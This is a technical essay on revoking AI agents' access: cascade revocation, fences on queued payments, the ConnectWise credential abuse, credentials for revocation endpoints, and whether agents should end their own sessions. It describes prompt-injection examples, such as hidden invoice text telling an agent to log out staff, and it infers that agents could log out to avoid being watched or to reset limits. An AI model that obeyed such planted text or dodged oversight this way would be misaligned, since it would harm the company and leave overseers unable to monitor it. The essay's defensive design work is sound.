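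Repeating a command could also cause confusion. If the reply to a revocation request is lost, the administrator may send the request again. The draft's example error has the description "does not exist or has already been revoked", so an administrator whose first request succeeded would see the same message as one who had mistyped the agent's name. This example is not quite consistent with another part of the draft, where Chen and Su assign a different error code to an unknown agent.

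These gaps are understandable in a first version. The security considerations section still says only "TBD". The IETF lists Chen and Su's text as an individual draft dated 27 April 2026 and due to expire on 29 October. It is unclear whether they have renewed it. The draft is a useful outline of what a cascade command needs, but a company could not yet rely on different servers to carry out the command in the same way.

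### Working down from the agent or up from the token

To carry out a cascade, the authorization server works down from the revoked agent, so it needs a complete record of who delegated to whom. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest working upwards instead. Each token contains a reference to its parent, and before a service acts on a request, it checks the token, then the parent, and so on up to the permission the user originally gave. The service refuses the request if any link in this chain has been revoked.

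In the holiday-planning example, the traveller can stop every booking agent by revoking the one token she gave to the coordinator, without knowing which agents the coordinator is using. A sub-agent started a second after the revocation gets no access either, because its delegation chain also leads back to the revoked token.

Checking every link in the chain slows each request. Suppose Dana's sub-agent has a chain of three links: its own token, the agent's token and Dana's grant. If each lookup takes 20 milliseconds and the service must finish one to find the next link, the request waits 60 milliseconds. A chain of ten would take 200 milliseconds. For 10,000 agents each making four requests a second, three links would mean 120,000 lookups a second. The service could store the results for parents that many sub-agents share, but this would lengthen the enforcement delay.

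A downward cascade adds no work to ordinary requests, because the server does it all when somebody gives the command, and revoking four agents and 15 tokens is a small job. The difficulty is keeping the record complete, since an agent might start a new sub-agent while the server is still going through the list. The server should therefore stop the revoked agent from delegating before looking for its descendants. The server also can't revoke tokens that another company's server issued.

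Revoking everything from the top takes less work if the authorization server writes the identifier of Dana's grant into every token that derives from it. The payment service then checks only that grant, however long the chain is, and rejects all of those tokens once the grant is revoked. This check can't stop just one branch, so if only the invoice-reading sub-agent has gone wrong, the company needs another way to stop it without stopping the agent that started it.

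Tokens narrowed offline make revocation harder. In some designs, an agent can create a weaker version of its own token for a sub-agent and sign it without contacting the authorization server. Dana's agent might turn a token for reading and paying invoices into one that can only read them. This is quick, and it limits what the sub-agent can do. But the server has no record of the new token and can't include it in a cascade, so it could correctly report revoking 15 tokens while a sixteenth still works.

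Revoking the parent token stops the narrowed one if the payment service looks up the parent. If the service checks only the signatures, both tokens keep working until they expire. Subramanian and Sengupta assume short validity periods for their tokens, which limits how long a revoked token can keep working.

### One worker with two sources of authority

So far, each sub-agent has had one parent. In practice, several people may share a sub-agent, and then a cascade can remove too much as well as too little. Zhu and Wang's paper focuses on a case like this. They call a source of authority, such as Dana's grant, a root.

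Suppose the same sub-agent also handles invoices for Dana's colleague Omar, under a separate grant from him. It has placed a message in a queue and reserved £4,200 at the payment service under Dana's grant. The administrator wants to end everything that depends on Dana's grant. Even after she receives confirmation that the task has been cancelled, revokes the token and sees the harness shut down, the sub-agent can still turn the reservation into a payment, because the queue had already accepted the message.

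Revoking the sub-agent would wrongly stop Omar's invoices too, but leaving it alone because Omar's grant is valid might let it complete Dana's payment. Chen and Su's command would handle this case badly because it names an agent rather than a grant and, by default, revokes all of that agent's tokens. An unlimited cascade from Dana's agent could therefore stop Omar's work while the message already in the queue still went through.

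Zhu and Wang propose recording which grants each piece of work depends on, and whether those grants are alternatives or are all required. If either Dana's grant or Omar's is enough for a job, the job can continue after Dana's is revoked. But if company policy requires both of them to approve a payment above £10,000, the payment can't go ahead without Dana's grant.

Even where Omar's grant is enough, the system must make a new authorisation decision under his current grant, for exactly the same remaining work, and keep a receipt. If it only replaced Dana's name with Omar's, the sub-agent could use his permission to do something he had never had the authority to order. The scheme would also fail if the sub-agent used one token for both people, because the payment service couldn't tell whose work the sub-agent was doing. The simplest protection is to give the sub-agent a separate token for each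 person it serves.

### The cut and the fences

Zhu and Wang's procedure for shutting down Dana's authority starts with what they call a cut. Each grant has a version number. The authorization server permanently retires the current version and issues no further authority under it. From then on, Dana's agent can't start another sub-agent or obtain a broader token. The cut doesn't stop work that already has authority, including the queued £4,200.

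Each provider therefore installs a fence at the last point where it can still refuse an action. For the payment service, that point comes just before it commits to sending the money. Once the fence is up, the service rejects any payment that relies on the retired version of Dana's grant, even one that has been in the queue since Thursday. Fences go up at slightly different times in different places, so a payment may get through between the cut and the fence. The provider must record each such payment with a receipt, but the procedure doesn't reverse it.

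The providers then have to account for everything that was under way, including messages between them. Suppose the invoice service checks its outgoing queue, finds it empty and then sends a payment instruction. The payment service checks its incoming queue just before the instruction arrives and finds it empty too. Both services report their queues correctly, but neither report includes the instruction in transit. Zhu and Wang give every message its own identity and require the records of sending and receipt to match one for one.

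A separate program, the verifier, examines these reports and reaches one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent** means that every listed provider has its fence in place and that all the old work has ended, moved to another valid grant or received a receipt.
- **Not quiescent** means that the verifier has found something definite, such as a live task or an unmatched message.
- **Indeterminate** means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

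Waiting longer never changes either of the last two verdicts to the first. This is inconvenient when a provider is offline, but Zhu and Wang have a good argument for it. Two outside services may look identical to their users even though only one still has a payment waiting. If neither service lets anyone inspect its queue or install a fence, no observer can tell which one has the payment. An administrator who sees "indeterminate" knows to call the provider.

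The quiescent verdict means only that Dana's retired grant can't cause anything new. Omar's work may be continuing, and the verdict doesn't reverse payments that left before the fence.

### What the tests showed

Zhu and Wang tested their design with 17 cases, all of which produced the outcomes they had registered. The most informative cases compared three ways of stopping the same action. In each, a worker program confirmed that it had scheduled the action. The test program then sent a cancellation, and the worker acknowledged it but tried to carry out the action anyway.

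The action went through in both runs with cancellation alone, and in the only run with cancellation and a cut. When a fence was added to these, the test system rejected the action in both runs. Since the worker had scheduled the same action before anyone intervened, the difference must come from the fence. The system also rejected the late action after a restart, and when a second process tried to use records it had loaded before the cut.

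In another case, involving the shared worker, the job continued under the second grant only after the system had moved it to that grant's current version. When a job needed both grants, the system refused to accept only one. In the two cases with missing evidence, the verdict was correctly indeterminate.

Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate checker to examine each run's records. Its findings matched all 17 results. They then altered the records in 44 ways, for instance by moving a message to after the cut, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the changes wouldn't show up as simple tampering. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions.

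Zhu and Wang designed the small program they tested, chose the cases and expected outcomes, and wrote the checker. The "payments" were entries in a local file, and no live provider took part. The results therefore support the claim that the program follows the design, and they illustrate why a cut needs a fence. They don't establish how often the problem occurs in real agent systems or whether a real payment company could install such a fence. Zhu and Wang make no claim about outside services.

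The design also depends on a complete list of providers and the routes between them. If Dana's agent uses a second payment service that nobody listed, the verdict doesn't cover it. A company with one payment service probably doesn't need the full procedure. It would get much of the benefit by having that service recheck the grant before each payment leaves the queue. The message matching matters more when work passes through several providers.

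### ConnectWise and the credentials left behind

An attack in October 2026 showed how access can outlast a revocation if someone has already used it to create more access. ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Its Cloud Backup product copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365, so each customer had given the application broad permissions. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that attackers obtained the application's credential, which worked at every customer that had approved it. Huntress, a security company, found successful sign-ins at more than 300 organisations.

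In at least one customer's system, a second ConnectWise application made itself a global administrator. Within about five minutes, it had added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other trusted applications, one of which belonged to Huntress. This happened a few hours before the main wave of sign-ins on 15 October, so the attackers had had another way in for about two days when ConnectWise disabled its applications on 17 October. According to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026), Huntress later found and removed the credential the attackers had added.

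ConnectWise acknowledged in its advisory that disabling the connections "does not reverse changes previously made inside a tenant" (one customer's part of Microsoft 365), according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. ConnectWise could cancel its own credential, but iTnews reports that the company couldn't see into customers' systems or tell which ones the attackers had entered, so each customer had to check its own.

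Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) quotes Microsoft's finding that AI agents working for a Chinese state-backed group used the stolen credentials to sign in to customers' systems. The group tried more than 2,250 tenants, at 2,900 attempts a minute. Most of the attempts failed, but CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that the wider campaign gained lasting, high-level access at many organisations.

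The response also left customers unable to restore lost data while the backup service was offline. Eurasia Review's commentary *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes the service's restoration, which began on 28 October and required customers to authorise a hardened version of the application and accept a gap in their backups. ConnectWise probably had little choice, because the attackers and the backup service were using the same identity. As with Omar's invoices, shutting down a shared identity stopped legitimate work without undoing everything the attackers had started.

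### Keys, accounts and other changes

A signing key is even more dangerous to leave behind than a single credential. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents that held a signing key could issue new administrator credentials. Revoking these credentials one at a time achieves little, because whoever has the key can make another. The company has to replace the key and ensure that every service rejects signatures made with the old one. This also invalidates legitimate tokens signed with the old key, so their owners need new ones.

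Revocation should therefore cover signing keys and any accounts that an agent has created, along with its tokens. Other changes can matter just as much. Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* reports that ConnectWise advised customers to check for unauthorised mail forwarding. A forwarding rule can keep sending out copies of messages without the attacker logging in again. A hijacked accounts-payable agent might similarly change a supplier's bank details. Dana could then approve a genuine invoice and send the money to the attacker, even after the company had revoked the agent and removed every credential it had created.

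The company can find such changes by listing everything the agent created or altered since a date before the trouble began. Huntress told administrators to check every application for credentials added since 13 October, two days before the main attack, and to disable the ConnectWise applications without deleting them. The search is much easier if the agent never had permission to create credentials or change bank details, because there is less to look for.

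The Eurasia Review commentary recommends a controlled drill in which a customer disconnects a supplier and then tests whether old tokens, new credentials, administrator roles and open sessions still work. The evidence should come from the customer's own logs and access tests, since the supplier can only confirm what happened on its own systems. Dana's company could do this on a small scale by scheduling a £1 payment, revoking the agent's grant and checking whether the payment still goes through. This would show whether the payment service checks its queue against revoked grants, but it wouldn't reveal an account that nobody knew the agent had created.

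## Who may call the revocation endpoint, and with what credential

To revoke an agent's grant, somebody must send a request to the authorization server's revocation endpoint, the web address where it accepts such requests. The server's rules determine whether the request is carried out. If they are too strict, nobody may be able to stop a hijacked agent in time, but if they are too lax, a stranger or the agent itself could cut off other people's access.

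### Handing back a token and ending someone else's access

The 2013 standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues covers an application revoking its own token. The harness of Dana's agent sends the token along with its client credentials, which identify the application. The standard requires the server to check those credentials first, then check that it issued the token to that application. The harness therefore can't revoke the token of the company's travel-booking agent, even if it has a copy.

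An attacker might try to guess tokens and revoke them, but Lodderstedt and colleagues consider this a small risk. The attacker would also need the client's credentials, or just its identifier if the client is an application that can't keep a secret. Anyone who had these and a valid token could do more damage by using the token than by revoking it. At worst, Dana would have to approve the agent again after a revocation.

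An administrator who wants to stop Dana's agent usually doesn't have its token, which is in the harness's vault, so she has to name the person or agent whose access should end. In Parecki's draft for revoking all of a user's tokens, an email address is enough to identify the user. Everyone in the company knows Dana's address, so the server has to decide whether to accept the request based entirely on the credential sent with it.

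GitHub, which hosts software code, runs a revocation endpoint that needs no credential. According to GitHub's *Revocation*, anyone who finds exposed tokens can submit them, and GitHub refuses requests from callers who log in. GitHub (2026) extended the service in March to tokens issued to connected applications. Accepting anonymous requests is safe because, as Lodderstedt and colleagues argue, a person who has the token could do worse than revoke it. GitHub notifies the owner but can't reactivate the token, so a malicious finder could still break somebody's tools. A special credential is much easier to justify when the caller only has to name a target rather than submit the token.

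### Why the user's identity is not enough

The argument for requiring a separate credential has four premises:

1. An agent acting for a user carries some of that user's authority.
2. An endpoint that accepts the user's identity therefore accepts the agent as well.
3. The agent can make mistakes, and other people can steer it with planted text.
4. A mistaken or malicious revocation does real harm.

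If all four are true, the endpoint should require something that the agent doesn't hold.

The first premise follows from delegation, since delegated agents use access rights given to the user, according to Microsoft's *What are agent identities*. For example, Microsoft Graph has a command that signs a user out of every application. A program can send the command to an address containing "/me", with a token that represents the signed-in user, and the server can't detect whether Dana or a program decided to send it. An endpoint that accepts Dana's identity could therefore accept her agent too. The token must carry a suitable permission. Microsoft recommends the narrow User.RevokeSessions.All, but the endpoint also accepts broader permissions, including User.ReadWrite.All. A company might grant the broader permission so that a program can update staff records, without realising that the program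 can now sign people out.

An agent might misuse that power by accident or because someone tricked it. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed specification for giving agents access to business applications, describes agents as "probabilistic callers". An agent may choose the wrong tool, use the right tool on the wrong target, or follow instructions hidden in the material it reads. For example, an invoice could contain an instruction in white text to end every session in the accounts department as a routine security step.

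Parecki warns that an endpoint able to log a user out of every device gives attackers a new way to deny service. This harm is easy to overlook because revocation only takes access away. If an attacker logged out the accounts department on the last day of the month, suppliers would go unpaid. An attacker could also log out the administrators who were investigating him.

OpenPort keeps revocation away from the agent by using two interfaces. The agent sends requests for data and payments to one set of addresses. People create and revoke the agent's keys through another, which Zhu and colleagues call the admin control plane. The agent's key gives it no authority there, so the white text on the invoice could at most make the agent send a request that the server refuses.

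### Whether a label or a missing scope would do

One could object that the server doesn't need a separate credential if it can distinguish Dana from her agent. A delegated token can name the agent as the "actor" working for Dana, so the server could refuse any revocation request from an actor. Or it could leave the permission to revoke out of the agent's token. Either way, Dana could revoke access with her ordinary login.

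This works if every request the agent makes carries that token. Suppose the token's scope covers reading and paying invoices. If the harness sends a revocation request, the server refuses it because the token doesn't include permission to revoke, regardless of what the model has read. The objection is right about this case, but it doesn't defeat the argument, because the agent doesn't hold that permission. A token issued to Dana with that one permission would be a separate credential.

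A server can also keep a list of permissions that agents may not hold, but someone has to anticipate every permission that belongs on it. Microsoft blocks a set of high-risk permissions for agents, such as the one for managing all applications. When Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agents, Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six that Compass considers dangerous. Most of the others may be harmless, and the test wasn't specifically about revocation. But it is safer to have the revocation endpoint accept only tokens with one specific permission, and to leave that permission out of all ordinary tokens, than to rely on such a list.

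The label and the missing permission don't help when the agent works inside Dana's own browser or shell, because its requests reach the server as hers. If it clicks "sign out everywhere", the server applies all of Dana's permissions. If Dana were an administrator, an agent in her browser could revoke anybody's access.

Some services restrict the type of credential that can revoke. A security tool from MITRE, an American research organisation, lets administrators revoke any user's token, but MITRE's *Admin revoke any user's token* requires the caller to have a login session. An agent that holds only an administrator's API token therefore can't do it. GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization* says that only a registered GitHub App can use the API to revoke organisation members' newer, "fine-grained" personal tokens, so a personal token that an agent finds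 in a shell won't work. But the organisation's owners can also revoke these tokens on a web page. An agent that controls an owner's browser could use that page, and one that controls the browser of an administrator of the MITRE tool would already have the login session.

For these agents, the server needs a check outside the browser and the shell, such as a touch on a hardware key or an approval on a phone. A password prompt is weaker because the browser may fill in the password for the agent. The approval screen should also describe the action, for example "Revoke 14 agents". Otherwise Dana might mistake her agent's request for an ordinary login and approve it.

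### A credential that can only revoke

The separate credential has to be elevated, meaning it permits something an ordinary login doesn't, but it need not permit anything else. A revocation credential only authorises revocation requests. A thief who stole it could do harm by stopping the company's agents, but couldn't read an invoice or make a payment.

Parecki recommends that if the caller uses an ordinary bearer token, its scope should permit only revocation requests, and no other type of token should include that scope. An authorization server with many customers should also give each customer's login provider its own credential, valid only for that customer's users, so that an attacker who breaks into one customer's login provider can't log out another customer's users.

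Microsoft offers some narrow permissions too. For a program that runs without a signed-in user, User.RevokeSessions.All is the only permission Microsoft lists for ending sessions. A third-party reference page, *AgentIdentity.EnableDisable.All*, describes a permission to enable or disable agent identities on behalf of the signed-in user. A credential with this permission is close to a revocation credential, but someone who stole it could also re-enable a disabled agent. To prevent this, a company needs to separate the power to disable an agent from the power to re-enable it.

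Administrators often work with much broader roles. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, disabling an agent blueprint in the admin centre requires at least the Agent ID Administrator role. The security company Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* showed that holders of this role could also take over service principals unrelated to agents. Service principals are the identities that applications have inside a customer's part of Microsoft's cloud. Taking over an application with strong permissions could give an attacker broad control of that part of the cloud, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026). Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 9 April. Until then, a company that gave an employee this role only to stop agents also gave them a way to take over unrelated applications.

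### A revocation request, step by step

Parecki's draft describes in detail how a caller should prove its right to revoke. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF and expired in August 2026. But Parecki works for Okta, which sells login services, and Okta's *Build Universal Logout for your app* describes a very similar system that customers can already use.

Suppose Dana signs in to the payment system through her company's login provider. At 17:00 an administrator decides to revoke all of Dana's tokens. She selects Dana's name in the login provider's admin centre, and the provider creates a signed statement for this one request. The statement is a JSON Web Token, or JWT, a common format for signed data. It contains six fields:

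| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The login provider's identifier | Shows whose key to check and which customer's users the caller may log out |
| `sub` | The caller's identifier at the provider | Shows which integration sent the request |
| `aud` | The exact address of the revocation endpoint | Stops anyone from using the statement at another server |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | Lets the server reject a second use |
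| `iat` | The time of creation | Dates the statement |
| `exp` | The time of expiry | Stops anyone from using the statement later |

Parecki recommends a five-minute lifetime, so this statement expires at 17:05. The provider signs it with a private key and sends it to the authorization server over an encrypted connection. The request body contains Dana's email address.

Putting the draft's rules into the order that Okta gives for the server's responses, the server proceeds as follows:

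1. It checks the signature against the provider's published public key, then checks the address, the expiry time and whether it has seen the identifier before. If any of these checks fails, it returns code 401.
2. It checks that the caller has permission to revoke, and returns 403 if not.
3. It checks the form of the request. If it doesn't recognise the way the caller has identified the user, it returns 400.
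4. It looks for Dana among the users whom this provider may log out, and returns 404 if it can't find her.
5. It starts revoking Dana's tokens and returns 204, or returns 422 if it can't log her out.

The server should authenticate the caller before it looks up the user. Otherwise a stranger could submit a list of email addresses and learn from the 404 responses which ones had accounts. An attacker who had taken over the login provider could still do this, but Parecki points out that each correct guess would log that user out. A burst of revocations would be easy to spot in the logs.

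Parecki words the protection against reuse inconsistently, writing in one place that the server "should" reject an identifier it has seen before and in another that it "must" check for this. A developer who followed the weaker wording might accept a copied statement until it expired. The stricter rule adds little work, because the server only has to remember each identifier for about five minutes.

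None of the signed statement's six required fields identifies Dana, whose address is in the unsigned body of the request. Someone who obtained the statement before the server received it could attach it to a colleague's address instead. The encrypted connection makes this difficult for an outsider, but it wouldn't stop malicious software on the provider's own machine. Adding Dana's identifier to the signed fields would prevent this substitution.

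Parecki suggests that the provider sign these statements with the same private key it uses for logins, because the authorization server already has the matching public key. This is convenient, but anyone who stole the key could also forge logins for every employee. The company's monitoring system therefore shouldn't hold it. The system could instead have the login provider send the request, or use a bearer token that permits only revocation.

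The `aud` field protects against a dishonest application. The login provider may send revocation requests to dozens of applications, and one of them could reuse the signed statements it receives against the others. Since the `aud` field in each statement names a single address, honest servers at other addresses will reject it. Okta supports only signed statements for these requests. Auth0 also gives each connection to a login provider its own revocation address.

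The request goes directly from one server to another. In some older logout systems, the user's browser carries the message to each application, so an agent controlling the browser might block it. Okta notes that its method works even if the user has no browser window open.

A developer who builds the endpoint should test it with the system that will call it. Okta's guide puts the user's identifier in a field called "subject", as early versions of Parecki's draft did, but later versions call the field "sub_id". A server that recognises only one of these names might reject a valid request in an emergency.

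Parecki's method also can't target a single agent, because it names a user. It logs Dana out everywhere and cuts off every agent that depends on her refresh tokens. Chen and Su's proposed command can name a single agent, along with its sub-agents, but they specify much less about the caller. They include a bearer token in their example and an error code for callers who lack permission, but they don't explain who should have permission, and their security considerations are still blank. A company that wanted to try the command could use Parecki's rules for the credential.

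### When no administrator is awake

Requiring a separate credential could leave users unable to stop their own agents. Suppose Dana wakes at 02:00 to a series of payment alerts, but the administrators who hold the credential start work at 08:00. At four requests a second, the agent could make 86,400 requests before then. The requirement is meant to prevent mistaken revocations, but here it would cause far more harm than it was likely to prevent.

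But the argument only requires a credential that the agent doesn't hold. Dana can hold one if she gets it through a channel the agent can't reach. She could open the company's agent page on her phone, where the server ignores any existing session and makes her log in again with her fingerprint. The page lists the agents she has approved. When she selects one, the server issues a credential that works once, expires after five minutes and can revoke only the grant she gave that agent. If this takes 30 seconds, the agent makes about 120 more requests.

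The agent must not be able to complete Dana's login itself. If the server emailed Dana a login code and her agent could read her mailbox, the agent could log in as her. It could also use a code sent by text message if her messages appeared on the computer it controls. People lose their phones, so the company still needs somebody on call who can confirm Dana's identity and stop the agent for her.

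Dana should be able to revoke only access that she has granted. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* draws a useful distinction in a product that connects agents to a company's data. Revoking a connection removes one user's authorised session, and she can reconnect by approving access again. Revoking the client cuts off everyone who uses it. Dana's page should offer the equivalent of revoking a connection, so that if she stops the agent by mistake, her colleagues can keep using it and she only has to approve it again.

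### Protecting the revocation credential

A credential that can stop every agent in a company is an obvious target for attackers, and so is anyone who holds it. A thief could use it to disable the agents that process orders, or to log out the people trying to remove him. The company can reduce this danger, but most precautions slow legitimate revocation.

The revocation credential should be kept in a separate system that no agent can read, not in the vault that holds the agents' tokens, a configuration file on an administrator's laptop, or a browser that an agent can use. A device that signs requests without revealing its key gives more protection, but the company must still control who can use it.

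A second administrator could approve large revocations. GitHub's *Revoke authorizations or tokens* distinguishes between acting against one member's credentials and against a whole type of credential across an enterprise, which is a sensible basis for deciding when to require approval. If finding a second administrator takes five minutes, each agent can make 1,200 more requests in that time. One administrator should therefore be able to stop a single agent without approval. For a large revocation, she might suspend the agents for 15 minutes while her colleague decides.

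A limit on the rate of revocation gives defenders time to notice a theft, but the company should count the agents affected rather than the requests. GitHub allows 60 requests an hour to its endpoint for exposed tokens, with up to 1,000 tokens in each, so a caller could submit 60,000 tokens in an hour. With a cascade, one request could stop every sub-agent below the agent it names. If the company allowed only 20 agents an hour, though, stopping all 10,000 of its agents would take 500 hours. Reaching the limit should therefore trigger a request for a second approval, so that revocation can continue in a genuine emergency.

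The company also needs an emergency credential, because a large revocation can disable the administrators' own tools during an incident. Buildkite, which runs automated software builds, warns in *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* that revoking an organization's access also cancels the administrator's own, including connections through Buildkite's command-line tool and remote MCP. The emergency credential should be offline and independent of the company's usual login provider, and every use of it should alert several people.

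Someone must also be able to revoke the revocation credential. A thief who stole it could log out each administrator who tried to cancel it, so the emergency credential should be able to cancel the revocation credential, and the revocation credential should have no power over the emergency one. If the company uses signed requests, it can tell the authorization server to stop accepting the stolen key. But if the company also uses that key for logins, employees won't be able to log in until the server accepts a replacement. That is a good reason to use a separate key for revocation, even though Parecki recommends sharing one.

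These precautions don't protect a company from an administrator who can change the rules. Zhu and colleagues state that OpenPort can't guarantee safety if a malicious administrator controls both the gateway and the admin control plane. Two-person approval has the same weakness unless changing the approval rule also requires two people.

### What four products require

Four products differ in how closely their documented rules tie revocation to the user's identity. JFrog stores software packages, and Zitadel is a login server.

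| Product | To end one's own access | To end someone else's access |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph | A token for the signed-in user, with an accepted permission | User.RevokeSessions.All, or a broader permission if acting for a signed-in user |
| JFrog | Any valid token belonging to the user | An administrator's token |
| Zitadel | The user's login, or the session's current token | The session's current token, or the `session.delete` permission |
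| Buildkite | Included when an administrator revokes access for the organisation | An administrator's access to the security settings |

JFrog comes closest to the risky arrangement described in the argument. Its *Revoke Token by ID* lets a user revoke her own tokens with any valid token. If Dana gave an agent one of her JFrog tokens, planted text could lead the agent to revoke the tokens that her other programs use. The agent could revoke a colleague's tokens only if Dana was an administrator.

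GitHub lets anyone revoke an exposed token by submitting it, whereas JFrog's *Revoke Token by Value* requires administrator privileges. This restriction seems to add little protection, because JFrog also lets a caller revoke the token he is using by writing "me" in place of its identifier. Somebody who found a leaked JFrog token could apparently revoke it this way.

Zitadel's `session.delete` permission resembles the single-purpose scope that Parecki recommends. According to Zitadel's *Terminate an existing session*, a caller needs the permission only to end another user's session without that session's token. An agent working in Dana's browser could end her session without the permission, because the server would treat the agent as Dana.

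None of the four sets of rules mentions a fresh login. They depend on a token, session or role that the caller already has, and an agent in the caller's browser or shell may be able to use it too. A company could add this check by making administrators log in again before they get the necessary role or token.

Buildkite's command is the hardest of the four for an ordinary user's agent to misuse, because only an administrator can run it. Administrators previously had to message Buildkite's support staff, so the command also shortens the delay in an emergency. But it doesn't revoke browser sessions or personal API tokens, and it doesn't affect approvals that users give after the administrator confirms it. An agent that controlled an employee's browser could open the approval page and restore its own connection a few seconds later, so the administrator would need to end that browser session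 first.

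## Should an agent be able to revoke its own session?

A separate revocation credential stops Dana's agent from using her identity to cut off other people, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should be able to end its own session with its own credentials. Several agent protocols allow this because a program should hand back a token when it has finished with it, but there are also reasons to forbid it.

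### What the rule forbids

A precise version of the rule would be that no request the agent's model initiates should be enough on its own to invalidate the agent's own token, session or grant. A person or a service outside the agent has to make that decision.

The agent can still stop working, decline a task, report that it has finished or ask somebody to revoke its access. An engineer can also program the harness to hand back the token at the end of every invoice run, because the model makes no choice there. But if the harness gives the model a "log out" tool, the model can revoke its own access even though it never sees the credential.

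### Four reasons for the rule

Text planted by an attacker could make an agent log itself out mid-task. Suppose the eleventh of 50 invoices contains a hidden instruction to log out, and Dana's agent obeys it at 02:00. Forty invoices then go unpaid. This weakness is familiar and is called prompt injection. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, leaves it to the model and the application to prevent such injection. It is an inference that an attacker would use prompt injection to log an agent out.

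The harm depends on how the agent gets a new session. If the harness gets one automatically, the run pauses for about a second, but the agent may read the same invoice and log out again. If the server has also ended the grant, Dana has to approve the agent again, so the run can't continue until she starts work at 09:00.

An attacker who can trick an agent into logging out might also be able to trick it into paying a fraudulent invoice, which would be worse. Singla treats revocation as a way to limit how long an attacker can exploit an injection, so a hijacked agent that logs itself out may even reduce the harm to the company. The risk of a forced logout is a reason against self-revocation, and it is strongest for an agent whose permissions are so narrow that an interruption is the worst thing it can cause.

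Ending a session can also cut short an investigation. Suppose administrators notice odd requests, remove the agent's permission to make payments, and watch what it does next to learn where its instructions come from. If the agent logs out, they lose that chance. They may also lose evidence, because revocation lets the server clean up data associated with a token, including session data (Lodderstedt et al.).

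The claim that an agent would log out to avoid being watched is an inference. A rule against agents revoking their own sessions couldn't stop an agent from avoiding observation anyway, because the agent could simply stop making requests. *Agent Auth Protocol*, a draft by de Campos and Engida that gives each agent its own identity, has the server treat an agent as expired after it has made no requests for long enough, 30 minutes in their example. A company can still keep the record of what the agent has already done and link it to any later session.

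A new session may also reset limits, warnings or risk scores. If the payment service allows 50 payments per session, an agent that logs out after the fiftieth could start again from zero. Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked might log out and back in if its requests keep failing, as people do with a faulty website. That agents would do this is an inference, but protocol designers have written rules about what a renewal is allowed to reset.

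De Campos and Engida use three clocks. In their example, an agent expires after 30 minutes without a request, or after 24 hours of continuous use. Reactivating it restarts these two clocks and removes any extra permissions it had gained. The third clock runs for seven days from the agent's creation, and reactivation doesn't restart it.

The seven-day limit applies to one agent identity. De Campos and Engida make revocation permanent, but the host (the registered environment in which agents run) can register a new agent. If an agent revoked itself on its sixth day, its replacement could run until day 13. The host would also have replaced the agent when the limit expired, so the agent gains little by revoking itself. A company that wants a firm limit on the work has to attach it to the host, the grant or the task.

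De Campos (2026) demonstrated such a replacement in *Full Workshop*. She revoked an agent that could read and send email, then asked it to read the last message it had sent. The connection reported the revocation, but the read succeeded because the system had created a second agent and the host's policy gave new agents read access by default. Sending another email required a new approval, which she refused.

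This was a single staged demonstration, and a person did the revoking, but it shows that the effect of a new session depends on the host's policy. Better Auth's *Agent Auth*, the documentation for software that implements the protocol, warns that the standard is not yet stable. The software also lets a developer grant new hosts every capability automatically. Under that setting, the replacement could presumably have sent email immediately.

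*The Agent Enrollment Protocol* (Kavian, 2026) deals with resets more directly. If an agent that already has a record with a service tries to enrol again, the service must return that record without resetting its dates or repeating the enrolment checks. This protects the history of one identity, though an agent that obtained a new identifier would presumably get a new record.

Finally, a half-finished task may be left without an owner. Suppose the agent reserves £4,200 at the payment service and logs out before confirming the payment. The harness can then neither complete the payment nor release the money. Zhu and Wang's tests showed that scheduled work can outlast a cancellation. The claim that this work would have no owner is an inference, and it assumes that a new session doesn't inherit the old one's tasks.

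De Campos and Engida provide for a handover in a related case. When a user takes over an agent that has been running without one, the server attributes the agent's history to that user and should also transfer the agent's resources. A company could do the same after an agent logs out. It would also need to do this after an administrator revokes a session, so unfinished work is a better reason to create a handover procedure than to forbid self-revocation.

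### The case for handing back the key

The best arguments for self-revocation come from a dispute about ordinary applications. In August 2020, Emond Papegaaij of Topicus KeyHub, who was building a revocation endpoint, asked the OAuth mailing list why the 2013 standard makes an application prove its identity before it can revoke a token. He argued that revoking a stolen token is the least harmful thing a thief could do with it, yet the standard forbids this. He planned to drop the identity check and revoke any valid token anyone submitted.

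A year later, he compared revoking a token to returning a key when you no longer need access to a building, and wrote that holding the key should be enough to let you return it. If a thief got hold of his tokens, he would want the thief to do nothing with them except revoke them. A leaked token should be revoked anyway, and perhaps the grant behind it too.

Papegaaij's practical argument concerned a command-line tool that runs in automated scripts. A script fetches the client credentials from a store, uses them to obtain an access token, does its job and revokes the token. Good practice is to discard the credentials as soon as possible, but under the standard the script must either keep them until the end or fetch them again to revoke the token. Papegaaij expected many scripts to leave the token active instead.

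The number of abandoned tokens could be large. Suppose 10,000 agents each run a two-minute job every hour, with tokens that last an hour. If every harness revokes its token when the job ends, about 333 tokens are live at any moment. If none does, 10,000 are live, which gives a thief about 30 times as many to look for. The check intended to protect tokens would also encourage each harness to keep its client credentials, which are more valuable to a thief because they can obtain new tokens.

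### What the other participants replied

Torsten Lodderstedt, the standard's editor, tended to agree with Papegaaij in 2020 but made an exception for sender-constrained tokens. A thief can't use a stolen copy of one to reach any data. If the server revoked any token it received, however, the thief could still use the copy to deny service to the legitimate application.

This exception matters more for agents, because new protocols tend to use such tokens. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft for agents, binds all three of its token types to a signing key. For sensitive operations, Singla requires proof that the caller holds the key. Papegaaij's argument depends on a thief being able to do something worse with a stolen token than revoke it, and these designs are meant to prevent that misuse.

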